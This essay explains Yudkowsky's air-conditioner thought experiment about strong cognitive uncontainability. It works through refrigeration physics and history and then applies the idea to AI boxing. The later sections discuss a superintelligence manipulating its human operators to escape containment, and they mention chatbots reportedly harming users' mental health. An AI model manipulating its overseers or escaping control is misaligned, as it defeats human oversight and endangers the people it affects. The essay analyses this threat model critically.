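# Yudkowsky's Air Conditioner Sent Back in Time: An Illustration of Strong Cognitive Uncontainability

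## The example and the idea it illustrates

The air conditioner sent back in time is a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, people in the Middle Ages receive the design for a modern air conditioner. They could examine every part of the design and still not be able to tell that the machine would cool a house, because it works by physical laws that nobody in their time knew. Yudkowsky uses the example to explain *strong cognitive uncontainability*, a property that a very capable AI might have relative to humans. An AI with this property knows facts that people lack and can use them in strategies that people wouldn't recognise as likely to work, even if they saw the whole strategy. Reading such an AI's plans before it carried them out would be a weaker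 safeguard than it might seem, because people could miss what the plans would achieve.

The example comes from Arbital, a website that its makers envisioned as a successor to Wikipedia. It came to hold a large body of writing on mathematics and on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers want. Yudkowsky pitched the site around the summer of 2014, according to *Arbital postmortem* (2018), and wrote roughly a quarter of a million words for it. The project ended in 2017. In 2025 the team that runs LessWrong, a forum for writing about rationality and AI, moved Arbital's public pages there, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

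Yudkowsky told the story on two Arbital pages, and the differences between them matter. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) describes people in the eleventh century who are trying to cool their house. They could understand a solution that brings in cool water from the nearby river and runs it over surfaces indoors. But a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration and no explanation, would not look to them like a "smart solution", because they don't know the physics that the machine relies on.

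The other page, *Strong cognitive uncontainability*, is now on LessWrong, and Arbital's *By Editor*, an index of the site, credits it to Yudkowsky. In its example, somebody asks a tenth-century person how a twentieth-century person might cool their house. The tenth-century person understands the problem and has ideas, some of them perhaps clever (build the house somewhere cooler, divert the stream through the living room), but air conditioning isn't among them. Yudkowsky then supposes that this person comes up with the exact blueprint for an air conditioner by chance. They still wouldn't expect it to cool anything until somebody told them how pressure relates to temperature, how electricity can drive a compressor motor, and so on.

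The tenth-century version is probably older. Its page has the identifier 2j, the July 2015 page has 9f, and Arbital seems to have assigned identifiers in the order pages were created. That would date the tenth-century version to between the summer of 2014 and July 2015.

Yudkowsky also gives shorter versions of the example. The one in Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an overview of the features that would make an AI powerful enough to worry about, is half a sentence long and has an eleventh-century person looking at a twenty-first-century blueprint. The later essay *AGI Ruin* moves the example to the thirteenth century. Any century would illustrate the idea, as long as the relevant physics was not yet known.

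### Chess and tic-tac-toe

The strong form builds on two weaker notions, and Yudkowsky explains both with board games.

*Vingean unpredictability* means being unable to predict an agent's exact moves because it is smarter than you are. An agent here is anything that picks actions to reach a goal, such as a chess program. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* opens with Vinge recalling that he tried to write a story about a mind greater than our own, and that the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

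Deep Blue was the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Hardly anybody can play that well, so hardly anybody can predict its moves, not even the programmers who built it.

The programmers could still predict that Deep Blue would try to win and would probably succeed. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. On every turn, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. (If you have no idea, you give each of twenty legal moves 5%.) Your expectations about the next move are then the same for both opponents, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a decent chance against RandomBlue. A move you thought improbable is bad news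 if Deep Blue makes it, because the program has probably found something better than you could see, but good news if RandomBlue makes it, because it is probably a blunder. So a person who can't predict a clever agent's moves can still be fairly sure where they will lead, as long as the person knows what the agent is aiming for.

*Cognitive uncontainability* is the broader notion. An agent is cognitively uncontainable, relative to us and in some domain of action, when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds. An agent that is uncontainable in one domain may not be uncontainable in another. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, where it will make moves the novice never imagined. In the wider world the same program is easy to contain, because the novice knows, as Yudkowsky puts it, that the program won't suddenly reach out and upset the board.

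The classic way for an agent to become uncontainable is to be smarter than humans. But a program that is less competent than a human overall can also be uncontainable, if it searches a part of the space of possibilities that humans handle badly and finds strategies nobody foresaw. Yudkowsky thinks that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. If so, when a system surprises us, we can conclude that our picture of its options was incomplete, but we need more evidence to conclude that it is cleverer than we are.

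A human who knows the basic strategies of tic-tac-toe plays it perfectly, so even a perfect opponent can't surprise them and can only draw. Hence no agent is uncontainable, or strongly uncontainable, in every domain. Chess has a property that Yudkowsky calls richness. According to Arbital's overview, a problem is rich when more computing power would yield improvements, large or small, on the best solution so far. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich, because anyone can explore it completely. A problem can also lack richness because it is too hard. If it has one excellent solution that no feasible search will reach, and everything around that solution is equally bad, a far smarter agent might do no better than a human.

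Yudkowsky says on both pages that the tic-tac-toe result holds only while the agent stays inside the game. Suppose a machine could use its own transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. It would then have options outside tic-tac-toe, and a human who knew the game perfectly would not have contained it. The general point is therefore true of formal games but gives limited comfort about machines, since every computer that plays a game is in the real world.

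### What the strong form adds

A chess novice knows the rules that Deep Blue's moves depend on, so with unlimited time the novice could in principle follow every line of play and see that a move is good. More time wouldn't help the medieval observer in the same way, because the air conditioner depends on rules the observer has never learned. This is why Yudkowsky writes, on the LessWrong page, that air conditioning is unavailable to the tenth century "not just because they don't think fast enough or aren't clever enough".

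The definition compares two judgements by the same observer. Let *K* be everything the observer knows, *s* a complete description of a strategy, *F* some true facts missing from *K*, and *W* the event that the strategy achieves its goal. An agent is strongly uncontainable for this observer, in this domain, if it knows *F* and has strategies available to it for which

P(*W* | *s*, *K*) is low, and P(*W* | *s*, *K*, *F*) is high.

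In the example, *s* is the blueprint, and *F* includes the relation between pressure and temperature. The first probability is low because hardly any of the devices someone might draw would cool a house, and the observer has no reason to think this one is an exception.

Yudkowsky revised the definition, and the revision history on LessWrong preserves an earlier version. In that version, the observer would not assign the agent's solutions "high expected value" without further background facts. Yudkowsky later changed "value" to "efficacy" and added the words "even being told the exact strategy". The first edit helps because the definition is about whether people can tell that a solution works, and someone who disliked cool houses could rate an air conditioner low in value while knowing that it worked. The second helps because, without the added words, a reader could think the definition was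 about solutions that nobody has thought of yet, which is only the ordinary, weaker kind of uncontainability.

On the same page Yudkowsky suggests that if we applied the full power of modern science and a lot of money to most real-world problems, not just home cooling, the best solutions would be ones that people in the tenth century couldn't verify. This is a conjecture, which he introduces with "arguably" and supports only with the cooling example. It covers only the best solutions, so there could still be plenty of worse ones, like the diverted stream, that a tenth-century person could check. In Arbital's overview Yudkowsky adds that if we don't know all the rules of a domain, we may be unable to set a low ceiling on how well an agent could do in it.

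The RandomBlue comparison shows that the definition must restrict what counts as background knowledge. Suppose the eleventh-century observer knows that the sketch comes from a civilisation with vastly better engineers, who drew it to cool a house. The observer then has an excellent reason to bet on the sketch, just as a chess player has reason to fear an odd-looking move by Deep Blue, but that reason doesn't come from the drawing. The first probability would be high, and the air conditioner would no longer illustrate strong uncontainability. The definition therefore has to leave the designer's reputation out of *K* and concern only what the observer can tell by inspecting the design. Trust in the designer can make up for not understanding the design only if the observer knows what the designer was trying to do. Someone who didn't know the sketch's purpose could be sure that it does something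 very well without knowing what.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses the term differently from Yudkowsky. He gives "cognitive uncontainability" as another name for the unpredictability of AI, our inability to predict precisely and consistently what a system will do. That is closer to the Vingean notion, and it fits the air conditioner badly, because the medieval observer already has the whole design and has nothing left to predict except whether it works.

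### Four claims about the observer

It's easy to come away from the example with a stronger conclusion than it supports, because "they wouldn't understand it" can mean several things. Here are four claims that somebody might make about the medieval observer:

1. They could not have invented the design.
2. They would not expect it to work on seeing it.
3. They would not understand it after seeing it work.
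4. They could not understand it even if somebody taught them.

Failing to think of a solution is different from failing to see that it would work. A neighbour who would never have thought of running river water through the house can see, on hearing the idea, that it would cool the place. By contrast, someone who imagines the blueprint by chance has the design without having searched for it, and still doesn't expect it to work. That makes the tenth-century telling the more careful of the two, because it removes the difficulty of coming up with the design and leaves only the difficulty of judging it.

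In Yudkowsky's definition of the strong form, the observer couldn't come up with the strategy and wouldn't expect it to succeed if they saw it. The definition doesn't cover what they would make of a working machine, and Yudkowsky explicitly excludes a demonstration. The page's last sentence could mislead a quick reader, since it mentions options that we "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance". The one-line summary in Arbital's index similarly describes an agent that wins "in ways humans can't understand in advance". "Understand" suggests a deep incapacity, but "in advance" limits it to the time before anyone switches the machine on. Somebody standing in front of a running air conditioner would soon notice the room getting colder, and would then have a reason to go back to the drawing and ask why. How far they'd get depends on what medieval craftsmen knew and on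 how much of the physics a working machine reveals.

In Yudkowsky's story, the medieval observer can be taught. Somebody explains pressure, temperature and electric motors to the tenth-century person, whose low estimate then becomes a high one. No explanation would do the same for a chimpanzee facing an air conditioner. The LessWrong page ends with a list of questions, one of which is whether a machine superintelligence (an AI that outperforms humans, and humanity as a whole, at all cognitive tasks) would have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them, which would put us in the chimpanzee's position. Yudkowsky leaves that open and rules out only one easy argument for answering no, which is that a person with enough paper could follow rules, step by step, that simulate some other mind understanding the machine. The person could finish the simulation without understanding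 the machine at all.

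## What a medieval engineer could learn from the design

Suppose the blueprint goes to someone well placed to judge it, such as an eleventh-century engineer who builds watermills and fountains. The engineer could study the drawing, ask someone to explain it, build and run the machine, and check it for harm. Yudkowsky's example allows only the first of these steps, so it matters how much the engineer would learn from the others.

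### Reading the drawing

A medieval engineer would recognize some of the parts, such as the pipes, the fans and something like a pump. The pipe forms a closed loop, partly inside the house and partly outside, and nobody pours anything into it. To see why this would cool a room, the engineer would have to know how a gas's temperature changes when you compress it and then let it expand.

A machine that runs on ordinary air shows this most simply. IIT Kanpur's *Refrigeration Cycle* describes one, of a kind that cools aircraft cabins. Take an ideal version, with no friction or leaks, on a day when the house and the garden are both at 300 K (27 °C):

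1. A compressor squeezes the air to five times its original pressure, with no time for heat to escape. The air reaches about 475 K (202 °C).
2. The air stays at high pressure and gives up heat to the garden until it is back at 300 K.
3. The air expands to its original pressure, pushing a piston or a turbine as it does so, and falls to about 189 K (−84 °C).
4. The cold air takes up heat from the house until it is at 300 K again.

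The temperatures follow from a formula that NASA's *Compression and Expansion* derives for the cylinder of the Wright brothers' engine:

T₂/T₁ = (p₂/p₁)^((γ−1)/γ)

Here T₁ and p₁ are the starting temperature (in kelvin) and pressure, and T₂ and p₂ are the final ones. The exponent depends on the gas through γ, which is 1.4 for air and makes the exponent about 0.286. Five to the power 0.286 is about 1.584, so compression multiplies 300 K by 1.584 and expansion divides it by the same number.

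The second step, releasing the compressed air's heat outdoors, makes the machine useful. Without it, the air would expand from 475 K straight back to 300 K and end up no colder than it started. Heating air in order to cool it seems strange if you don't know the formula, so an engineer who correctly worked out that the compressor heats the air might well conclude that the drawing showed a heater.

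Each kilogram of air warms by 111 degrees in the house and cools by 175 degrees in the garden, so it releases more heat outdoors than it absorbed indoors. The extra heat, enough to warm the air by 64 degrees, comes from whatever drives the compressor.

A household air conditioner does the same job with a refrigerant, a fluid that switches between liquid and gas as it circulates. At low pressure, the liquid boils in the indoor coil at perhaps 5 °C and absorbs heat from the room. The compressor squeezes the vapour, which heats it and raises the temperature at which it condenses to perhaps 45 °C. It can therefore condense in the outdoor coil and release its heat there even on a hot day. A narrow valve then lets the pressure drop, some of the liquid turns to vapour, and the rest returns indoors cold. Yudkowsky writes that the tenth-century person needs to hear how pressure relates to temperature,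 which covers both the fact that squeezing a gas heats it and the fact that a liquid boils at a higher temperature under more pressure.

### What the engineer already knew

The engineer would know more about cooling than Yudkowsky's examples of river water and a better building site suggest. *Cooling devices in the Abbasid era (Badhang as a model)* (2017), by دلي, dates the arrival in the Arab lands of the badhang, a Persian device that brings outside air into a building, to the Abbasid era (750–1258). Ice houses are far older. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, the first written references to one come from the kingdom of Mari on the upper Euphrates in the eighteenth century BCE, where the court seems to have used mountain ice mainly to cool the king's wine. Foreman's *How We Kept Cool Before Air Conditioning* also describes the wet reeds that ancient Egyptians hung in their windows and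 the water-powered fans of Song China (960–1279).

Most of these methods move air or bring in existing cold from sources such as rivers or last winter's ice. None of them compresses anything. People kept using such methods for a long time. In 1734 British politicians asked John Theophilus Desaguliers, a former assistant to Isaac Newton, to cool the House of Commons, and Foreman reports that he built a system of wind towers, pipes and hand-cranked fans.

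Evaporation is the method closest to the modern machine, since a wet reed can be colder than anything around it. That might well have given the engineer a clue if somebody had said that a liquid was boiling inside the indoor coil, but the drawing shows a sealed pipe, with nothing getting wet and no water running out. Evaporation is also only half of the cycle. The reed loses its water for good, whereas the machine gets its liquid back by condensing the vapour in a coil that is hotter than the summer air. Medieval distillers knew that vapour turns to liquid when it meets something cold, but they had no reason to think that squeezing it would let it condense in a hot coil.

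The fire piston looks like a better clue. It is a small tube, closed at one end, with a tight piston and a bit of tinder inside. Pushing the piston in quickly heats the air enough to light the tinder. An effective fire piston has to compress the air to a fifth of its volume, which by NASA's equations would heat it from 300 K to about 570 K, or nearly 300 °C. This compression is also the first step of the cooling cycle, so somebody who regularly lit fires this way would already be using that step.

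It is uncertain whether any medieval person used a fire piston. Science Museum Group's *Fire-piston, Philippine Islands* places the invention in Southeast Asia and the Pacific Islands, at an unclear date "assumed to be prehistoric". Fox (1969), in *The Fire Piston and Its Origins in Europe*, notes that European travellers seem to have first observed it in Asia only in the 1860s. He suspects that Europeans had brought it there, but admits that his evidence doesn't settle the matter. Neither account places a fire piston in medieval Europe or the Middle East.

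People could also use one without understanding it. When the physicist Joseph Mollet demonstrated the effect in Lyon in 1804, some of his audience thought the fire came from friction, oxidation of the metal, or the lubricating oil. In 1798, when a French journal reported that air rushing out of a compression pump turns very cold, its editor mistakenly attributed the cooling to evaporation. Smiths in Southeast Asia had long pumped air with piston bellows, but Fox argues that the air escaped too easily to heat up much, and that a smith would have thought any warmth came from the furnace.

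### Dating the missing physics

*A Brief History of Refrigeration* (2022), from the International Institute of Refrigeration, counts Robert Boyle (1627–1691) among the pioneers who studied heat and cold. Boyle's law says that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, but it holds only if the temperature stays the same, so someone who applied it to the air conditioner would miss the temperature changes that make the machine work.

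The Scottish physician and chemist William Cullen made the relevant observations. He noticed that ether gets colder as it evaporates, and in 1755 he made a little ice by evaporating a liquid at low pressure (water according to IIR, ether according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Chilly Reception*). According to Fox, he was also the first to observe, in the same year, that air changes temperature when it expands or contracts.

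Even then, people greatly underestimated the effect. Most eighteenth-century experiments suggested that squeezing air to half its volume would warm it by a few degrees at most, because the heat leaked away before the thermometer could register it. In 1802 Jean-Baptiste Biot, working on an idea of Pierre Simon Laplace's, calculated from the speed of sound that the air would warm by about 100 °C. (The modern formula gives 96 °C for air that starts at 300 K.) John Dalton's experiments, which became widely known at the end of that year, confirmed that earlier estimates had been far too low.

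This makes Yudkowsky's historical premise safer than it needs to be. A well-read scientist of 1790 could have known that compression heats air and expansion cools it, and still reasonably expected the air machine in the drawing to cool a room by a degree or two, if at all. The medieval engineer didn't know that fact, and there would be no reliable number for the effect for some seven or eight centuries.

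### Asking for an explanation

In the tenth-century version of the story, an explanation is enough to change the person's mind. That seems right, provided the engineer can test each claim in it. A visitor from the future could have the engineer light tinder with a fire piston to show that compressing air heats it, then feel the cold air escaping from a pressurized vessel to show that expansion cools it.

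The engineer might still take a while to learn that compressing air heats it. The European fire piston began with a workman at the Saint-Étienne armoury, who noticed in 1802 that a scrap of linen had caught fire in the pump of an air gun. Mollet reported this to the Institute in Paris that December, but the two referees couldn't reproduce it. Nobody in Paris managed to light tinder this way until February 1804, and Fox suggests that interest in Laplace's result made the Parisians readier to accept the explanation. These professional scientists had thermometers and good pumps. The engineer would have neither, but would have a teacher who already knew the answer.

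### Building it and running it

Understanding the design would not be enough to build the machine. A household unit needs an electric motor and a supply of current, without which even a perfect medieval copy of the motor would not run. It also needs joints that hold a gas under pressure for years, and a refrigerant. No medieval workshop could have made a modern refrigerant.

The air machine would be easier, because a waterwheel could drive it and air is free. But a leather washer would leak long before the air reached five times atmospheric pressure. Fox describes a typical piston bellows as four to six inches wide, and holding a five-inch piston against air at that pressure takes about half a tonne of force.

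A lot of engineering was left to do once the physics was known. The American doctor John Gorrie, who had been cooling feverish patients with a pan of ice hung from the ceiling, patented a machine in 1851 that made ice by compressing air. It failed commercially. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Beating the Heat* attributes the failure to cost and inefficiency, while Gizmodo's *We could have had AC 50 years earlier* attributes it to a campaign by the ice trade. One New York newspaper mocked Gorrie for thinking he could make ice "as good as God Almighty". Willis Carrier's first electric unit was installed in a Brooklyn printing works in 1902 to stop damp air from warping the paper. Designers didn't produce the familiar household units until the early 1930s, about 175 years after Cullen made ice.

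So suppose the visitor leaves a finished machine and something to power it. The engineer can now find out whether it cools without any idea of how. Here is an invented illustration. The engineer starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this odd box cools a room. Each test is one that a real cooler passes 95% of the time and a useless box passes 1% of the time, by luck. A pass is then 95 times likelier from a real cooler, so it multiplies the odds by 95:

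odds after *n* passes = (1/999) × 95ⁿ

One passed test raises the engineer's confidence to about 9%, two raise it to 90%, and three to 99.9%. The engineer goes from near-certain disbelief to near-certain belief in an afternoon of tests, without using any physics.

The calculation depends on the tests being independent, and a careless engineer could repeat the same mistake three times. The box contains a fan, and moving air feels cool on the skin even when it is no colder. If a useless box that fooled the engineer once would fool them every time, three passes would leave the chance at about 8%, roughly the same as after one pass. The engineer has no thermometer, since practical ones came in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but could check whether soft tallow sets in the draught. A working machine could also fail the test if nobody knows to put the hot end outdoors. When the whole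 machine stands inside a closed room, the room gets warmer, because the machine gives off more heat than it takes in.

This is consistent with Yudkowsky's example, in which eleventh-century observers see the sketch but nobody runs the machine. But it limits what the example can support, because the engineer is helpless only until someone runs the machine. That stage can be short if a trial takes few resources and its failure does no damage.

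### Looking for harm

Three successful tests would show that the machine cools but would reveal very little about its other effects. The engineer would quickly notice some dangers, such as a shock from a bare wire, or choking fumes from a leak if the refrigerant were ammonia. Others might take longer to appear than any test would last.

This happened with refrigerants called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Early refrigerators used ammonia, sulphur dioxide and other gases that could poison a household. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and colleagues, working for General Motors, developed CFCs as a safe replacement. In 1930 Midgley inhaled some in front of an audience of chemists and breathed it out over a candle, which went out, to show that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable. People had checked CFCs for the harms they knew about and found none.

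For more than forty years, CFCs cooled as intended. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases were stable enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them up and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, and the ozone layer shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to phase out CFCs.

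No test on a single machine, however long it ran, would have revealed the damage to the ozone layer, because it happened many kilometres up and came from the combined leaks of a great many machines. The stability that made CFCs harmless in a kitchen also let them reach that height. The engineers of 1930 understood the cooling cycle completely, but in judging harm they were in roughly the same position as the medieval engineer with the blueprint, because they lacked a fact that would have changed their verdict. Their successors had to reconsider the replacements as well. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) also deplete ozone, and the McGill Office for Science and Society notes that governments added them to the phase-out in 1992. The most widely used HCFC also warms the climate about 2,000 times as strongly as carbon dioxide.

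## From air conditioners to human minds

The engineers who approved CFCs lacked a fact about the upper atmosphere, but when Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner to argue about AI, the missing facts are about the human mind. He does this in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (June 2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect a superintelligence to kill everyone. In the edition on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) website, the air conditioner appears only in item 36, which is about AI boxing, or keeping an AI safe by restricting its contact with the outside world.

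Yudkowsky says the air conditioner baffles people in the thirteenth century because it exploits regularities of the world that they don't know. He says we understand human thought and human brains very poorly, and lists some odd things that brains do: optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania, afterimages. A superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe, but in a domain as complicated and badly understood as the human mind, he thinks we should expect to lose to "magic", a strategy that we could look at in full and still not see why it succeeds. A boxed AI still has human operators, who "are not secure systems", so he concludes that boxing can only work on relatively weak AIs.

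The odd phenomena support only part of this. An afterimage shows that an input can affect a brain in a way the person didn't choose, and many optical illusions persist after somebody has explained them. But an afterimage doesn't make people do what someone else wants. For the operators to be insecure in the way Yudkowsky means, there must also be inputs that push a person's decisions in a chosen direction, even when that person is on guard. Psychosis and mania do change decisions drastically, but their usual causes are illness and drugs rather than anything the patient read.

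Yudkowsky later pointed to more direct evidence, telling Chris Williamson on the podcast Modern Wisdom in 2025 that AI chatbots had driven some users insane and then argued against anyone who told the user to get some sleep. If he is right about the cause, conversation alone can badly damage some minds, even when nobody designed it to. These users weren't trained operators watching for trouble, so it's hard to know how far the cases apply to an AI kept in a box.

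A box could also fail if the AI were merely very persuasive. Con artists fool people every day with tricks that the victims understand afterwards, and an AI might do the same. So you can doubt boxing without the air conditioner example. The example matters for the further claim that more careful operators who could read the AI's whole strategy wouldn't be much safer. (In items 28 to 30, Yudkowsky argues more generally that people can't check a powerful AI's plans by inspecting them.) The operators are worse off than the medieval engineer in one respect, because the AI's message acts on the same minds that have to judge it, whereas studying the blueprint didn't affect the engineer's judgement.

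Yudkowsky treated boxing as more of an open question on the page that defines strong uncontainability. He asked whether a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, could keep an AI away from human psychology and leave it only options too few and too simple to be interesting. He also asked how confident anyone could reasonably be that they had contained an AI with no rich output channel, and whether the best figure was closer to 20% or 80%.

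### Building the machine, or opening a portal

The definition of strong uncontainability concerns an observer who doesn't *expect* the strategy to work, but in item 36 Yudkowsky writes about not understanding *why* it works. An operator who knows that a certain message would make them obey the AI can refuse to read it, even with no idea why it would have that effect, but an operator who expects the message to do nothing will read it. The argument against boxing therefore rests mainly on operators failing to expect the effect.

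In episode #368 of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2023), Yudkowsky puts more weight on the missing explanation. The people of the past build the air conditioner from the design, cold air comes out, and they still don't understand why, which is how he defines magic. This is a stronger claim about the observers than the one on the Arbital pages, but it is believable. General anaesthetics are a real example, and they act on brains. Surgeons have used them since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how they take away consciousness. But hospital staff know that they work, and keep them locked up. People who have watched a puzzling machine run can take precautions that wouldn't occur to someone who has only the design.

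In the 2025 interview with Williamson, Yudkowsky replaces the blueprint with a time portal. People in 1825 hear that a portal to 2025 is about to open and wonder whether to worry. Somebody reasons that their soldiers are brave and that few enemies can fit through the gap, but then a tank comes through, or a person with a tactical nuclear weapon.

This story is more threatening than one about an air conditioner, but the tank illustrates only the weaker idea that we can't list all of an opponent's options. An artillery officer of 1825 who saw drawings of a tank would have recognised the gun and the armour and soon grasped the danger. The nuclear weapon is closer to the original example, since nobody in 1825 knew that atoms had nuclei, let alone that splitting them could release energy. The air conditioner would have been a poor example in this story, because by 1825 physicists had a decent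 estimate of how much compression heats air.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more general prediction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to a *Book Review*, they expect AIs to invent technologies and techniques that nobody is considering. The reviewer agrees, but thinks a superintelligence would achieve its goals even without such inventions, and so would still be dangerous.

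### How much is left to discover

Whether the example applies to us depends on how much we still don't know. Yudkowsky listed arguments on both sides when he defined strong cognitive uncontainability.

One argument that we are missing a lot is that domains such as human psychology look very complicated, with many pathways that nobody has mapped. The ways people have found to exploit human psychology often came as a surprise, and we should probably expect more. Yudkowsky also argues from history that the tenth century couldn't have contained the twentieth, although everybody involved was *Homo sapiens*, and he asks why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

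The history is less one-sided than his question suggests. Archimedes' law of the lever still holds after more than two thousand years. Later physicists showed that Newton's laws fail at very high speeds and very small scales, but engineers still use them to build bridges.

Yudkowsky accepts that we know some domains well. We can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around atoms, but an atom is lead because it has 82 protons in its nucleus. Typical chemical energies are around a million times too small to change that number.

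The same sort of knowledge puts a limit on future air conditioners. To move an amount of heat *Q* from a room at temperature T₁ to a garden at a higher temperature T₂, any machine must do work of at least

W = Q × (T₂ − T₁) / T₁

Moving 3,000 joules of heat a second from a room at 295 K (22 °C) to a garden at 308 K (35 °C) takes at least about 132 watts. We could therefore reject a blueprint from the year 3000 for an air conditioner that supposedly does this with 50 watts, without understanding any of its parts.

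The formula doesn't quite settle what is possible, because it assumes that the heat goes into the garden. Some modern roof coatings radiate heat through the atmosphere into outer space, and can stay cooler than the surrounding air without power. They break no law of physics, but the formula doesn't account for heat leaving that way. There is a similar exception for turning lead into gold, which a particle accelerator can do in minute quantities. So even in a well-known domain, a person can apply the laws correctly and still be wrong about which options exist.

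Yudkowsky's other argument against strong uncontainability comes from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large and old universe. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had visited before, aliens could have reached us from much further away, and their absence would be even harder to explain. This is some evidence against such physics, and so against the most extreme powers a superintelligence might have, though Yudkowsky calls it weak. It also applies only to powers whose effects would be visible from astronomical distances. An alien civilisation could be very good at manipulating minds without our seeing any sign of it through a telescope.

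### The laws of everyday life

Probably the best case that the medieval predicament can't recur comes from a paper on another subject, the physicist Sean Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). Carroll argues that we already know all the physical laws underlying everyday life, including biology, chemistry and technology. Physicists have plenty to learn about dark matter, black holes and the early universe, but on this view none of it noticeably affects a kitchen or a brain.

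Newton's mechanics didn't specify where it would fail. Physicists now describe particles and forces with effective field theories, which specify the range of energies in which they apply. Once experiments have confirmed such a theory across that range, discoveries at higher energies shouldn't overturn it there. An unknown particle could matter in daily life only if it interacted fairly strongly with ordinary atoms. But a rule called crossing symmetry implies that collisions between ordinary particles would then also produce it, and physicists would have found it by now. Experiments also rule out any new force strong enough and long-range enough to notice.

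If Carroll is right, no AI will cool a house or influence a person using a basic law unknown to physicists. That makes our position different from the tenth century's. But knowing the basic laws doesn't tell you everything they make possible, and Carroll doesn't claim it does. The relation between pressure and temperature, for example, follows from how huge numbers of molecules move and isn't itself a basic law. A medieval engineer who had memorised Carroll's equations would still not have known what the compressor was for.

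Working out the consequences of the laws by brute force is often hopeless. An exact quantum description of *n* particles, each with two possible states, can take 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a brain has far more than 300 particles. An agent might still find a shortcut from the laws to some useful result. So the missing fact *F* in the definition can be something that follows from what we already know but that nobody has derived.

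Protein folding is a precedent for this. When Yudkowsky used to suggest that a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, critics asked how it would manage without computers the size of planets. In MIRI's edition of the essay, he remarks drily that this objection has become less common since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 relied on no new physics. Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the objection that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics, one of the chapter topics listed in the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*. According to the *Book Review*, one of their replies is that a superintelligence could at least do what nature already does, such as make grass that copies itself and trees that grow largely out of air.

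Carroll's argument is more reassuring about exotic machines than about item 36. Nobody uses particle physics to predict what a person will do, and psychology has no law like the conservation of energy that limits how far people can be persuaded.

### Intelligence or centuries of experiment

The tenth-century person and the twentieth-century person have the same kind of brain, but the second can draw on a thousand more years of other people's discoveries. So the example directly illustrates the power of accumulated knowledge. Showing that a more intelligent agent would quickly gain such knowledge by itself requires a further argument.

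There is some reason for doubt. The key facts about refrigeration came from experiments, and some came from accidents like the burning linen at Saint-Étienne. By Yudkowsky's own rough figures, modern humans had been developing for 40,000 years before they began farming, so good brains alone didn't bring rapid progress.

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for a broader version of this point. In a long series of blog posts and a live debate in 2011, he and Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly AI would advance. In a later interview with Richard Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson says that single innovations have usually made a modest difference to one region or industry, and that the world has progressed through the sum of a great many of them. He considers a corporation a superintelligence of sorts, since it is far more capable than any one person and can improve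 itself, yet it improves slowly and doesn't take over the world. Hanania objects that humans improve things far faster than chimpanzees do, so something smarter than us might outpace us in the same way. Hanson replies that people already put their money and talent where they yield the most improvement, and that the progress we see is the result.

This fits the air conditioner well, since it depended on motors, seals, refrigerants and power stations that different people developed for different reasons. The point applies less well to the human mind, because persuading someone doesn't require manufacturing anything.

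Other critics argue that reasoning can't replace observation. *That Alien Message*, an animation of a Yudkowsky story, gives people a thousand years to work out the biology of some aliens. One commenter objects that nobody could deduce how a creature reproduces from a video of it touching a rock. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI complains that Yudkowsky overstates what intelligence alone can do, and cites his 2008 claim that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity "as a hypothesis". That qualification makes the claim more modest than it sounds, but also less useful here, because a strongly uncontainable agent has to *know* the missing facts, and considering the right hypothesis isn't enough.

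In item 1 of the essay, Yudkowsky replies with the example of AlphaZero, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying any human games. He adds that a much smarter mind could learn from less evidence than people need. At best, a yes-or-no observation with two equally likely answers halves the possibilities, so 20 such observations would be enough to pick out one of a million equally likely hypotheses. Science has never been close to that efficient, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

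It is less clear how much of that room an AI could use. The figure of 20 assumes that the right hypothesis is already on the list and that every observation splits the list in half. AlphaZero knew the rules of Go and could quickly play millions of games, so it did run experiments. AlphaFold 2 learned from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Both successes suggest that an AI can do centuries of work in a short time when it has a fast simulator or a large body of data. They are much weaker evidence about problems where it has neither. Epoch AI, in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, complains that almost nobody is trying to estimate how long an advanced AI would take to develop a particular technology, or what resources it would need.

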